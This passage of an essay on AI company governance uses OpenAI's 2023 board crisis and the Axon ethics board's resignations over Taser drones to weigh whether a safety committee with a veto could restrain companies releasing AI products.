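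Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his home and began making calls. Investors and employees pressed for his return, and by Saturday the directors were reportedly willing to take him back. But on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research group.

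According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the directors the same day. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had told the employees it had jobs for all of them. Many employees also hoped to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt.

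Altman returned as chief executive on November 22, though not yet as a director. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Microsoft had no legal power to reverse the directors' decision, but it didn't need any because it could offer the staff jobs elsewhere. The directors could hardly pursue OpenAI's mission with the 30 or so people who hadn't signed the letter.

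Even people who had helped bring about Altman's dismissal changed sides. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told the directors about problems with Altman's management but was the first to sign the letter, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed it too. This is a problem for Ferreras, because a workers' chamber with a veto would probably have used it to keep Altman. Employees who could vote in secret, without worrying about their jobs or their share sale, might have been more divided.

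### Toner's explanation

In a May 2024 interview, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, accused Altman of withholding information for years and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (partly transcribed in Marcus, *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*). She said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* counts four more examples in her account. Toner thought many employees had backed Altman because they believed the company would otherwise collapse, or because they were afraid to oppose him.

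Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, disputed her account. They replied that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The directors' reply about ChatGPT suggests that if a safety committee could veto only new models, managers could launch a hugely popular product on an old model without asking the committee.

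Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who left, concluded that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves when they are under pressure to make a profit. Toner testified at a Senate hearing on AI in September 2024. According to Ferreras, she wants government regulation and industry-wide standards, backed by public pressure and protection for whistleblowers.

A committee that refused one release would ask much less of employees and investors than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. The chief executive would keep his job, and few engineers would resign over a three-month delay. The committee could also cite a particular test result, whereas OpenAI's directors gave the staff only a vague explanation. Their defeat therefore doesn't show that a narrower veto would fail. But if a refusal threatened the company's survival and a competitor offered everyone a job, committee members might also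 give in, however strong their legal rights. Protection from removal would not have kept Toner and McCauley on the board, because they agreed to leave as part of the settlement.

A veto is also useless if the committee never hears about a danger. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers, who said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Even if the company had good grounds, employees who are unsure why their colleagues were fired may keep quiet.

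### The resignations at Axon

Axon's AI ethics board could only advise, so its members had to rely on persuasion, publicity and the threat of resigning. This worked fairly well for several years. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The board then spent more than a year considering Project ION, a plan to fit Tasers to drones, and in May 2022 it voted 8–4 against a small trial.

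The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* explains that the board took seriously the chance that police would use a Taser drone instead of a gun. But most members feared that officers would misuse the weapon and that some police agencies would not enforce the rules. They also wanted Axon to promise never to release a drone that could fire by itself, and to require police agencies to get lawmakers' approval before using a Taser drone.

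On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. The board had never considered that use, and its members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Four days later, nine of the twelve members resigned. (Twelve members had voted in May, though some accounts say the board had eleven.) Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation and regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

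Axon remained interested in armed drones after the resignations. In September 2022 it set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executives, to review a limited number of products each year. In 2023 it said it still saw a future for robots with "less-lethal" weapons and bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). It had not yet shipped a Taser drone to any customer. A charitable foundation asked Axon's shareholders to vote to stop the project, and complained that Smith had not promised to follow the new council's advice either.

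A veto might have helped Axon's ethics board, depending on its terms. A vote of 8–4 against the trial would have blocked it if a simple majority was enough, but not if a refusal needed three-quarters of the members. A veto over trials would not have stopped Smith from announcing his plan for schools, but it would have given members a good reason to stay, because they could have used it once Axon had something to test.

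Axon's pause is only weak evidence that resignations could stop an AI company from releasing a model. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told MPR News that Axon was at least a couple of years away from having a product, so it gave up little by waiting. A company with a finished model and a launch date next week would have much more to lose.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who also resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". The board's best-known success, persuading Axon to give up facial recognition, lasted six years. In December 2025, the company began testing the technology on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, Sentinel Colorado reported. Friedman thought there had been too little public debate and expert testing, but he was no longer on the board to object.
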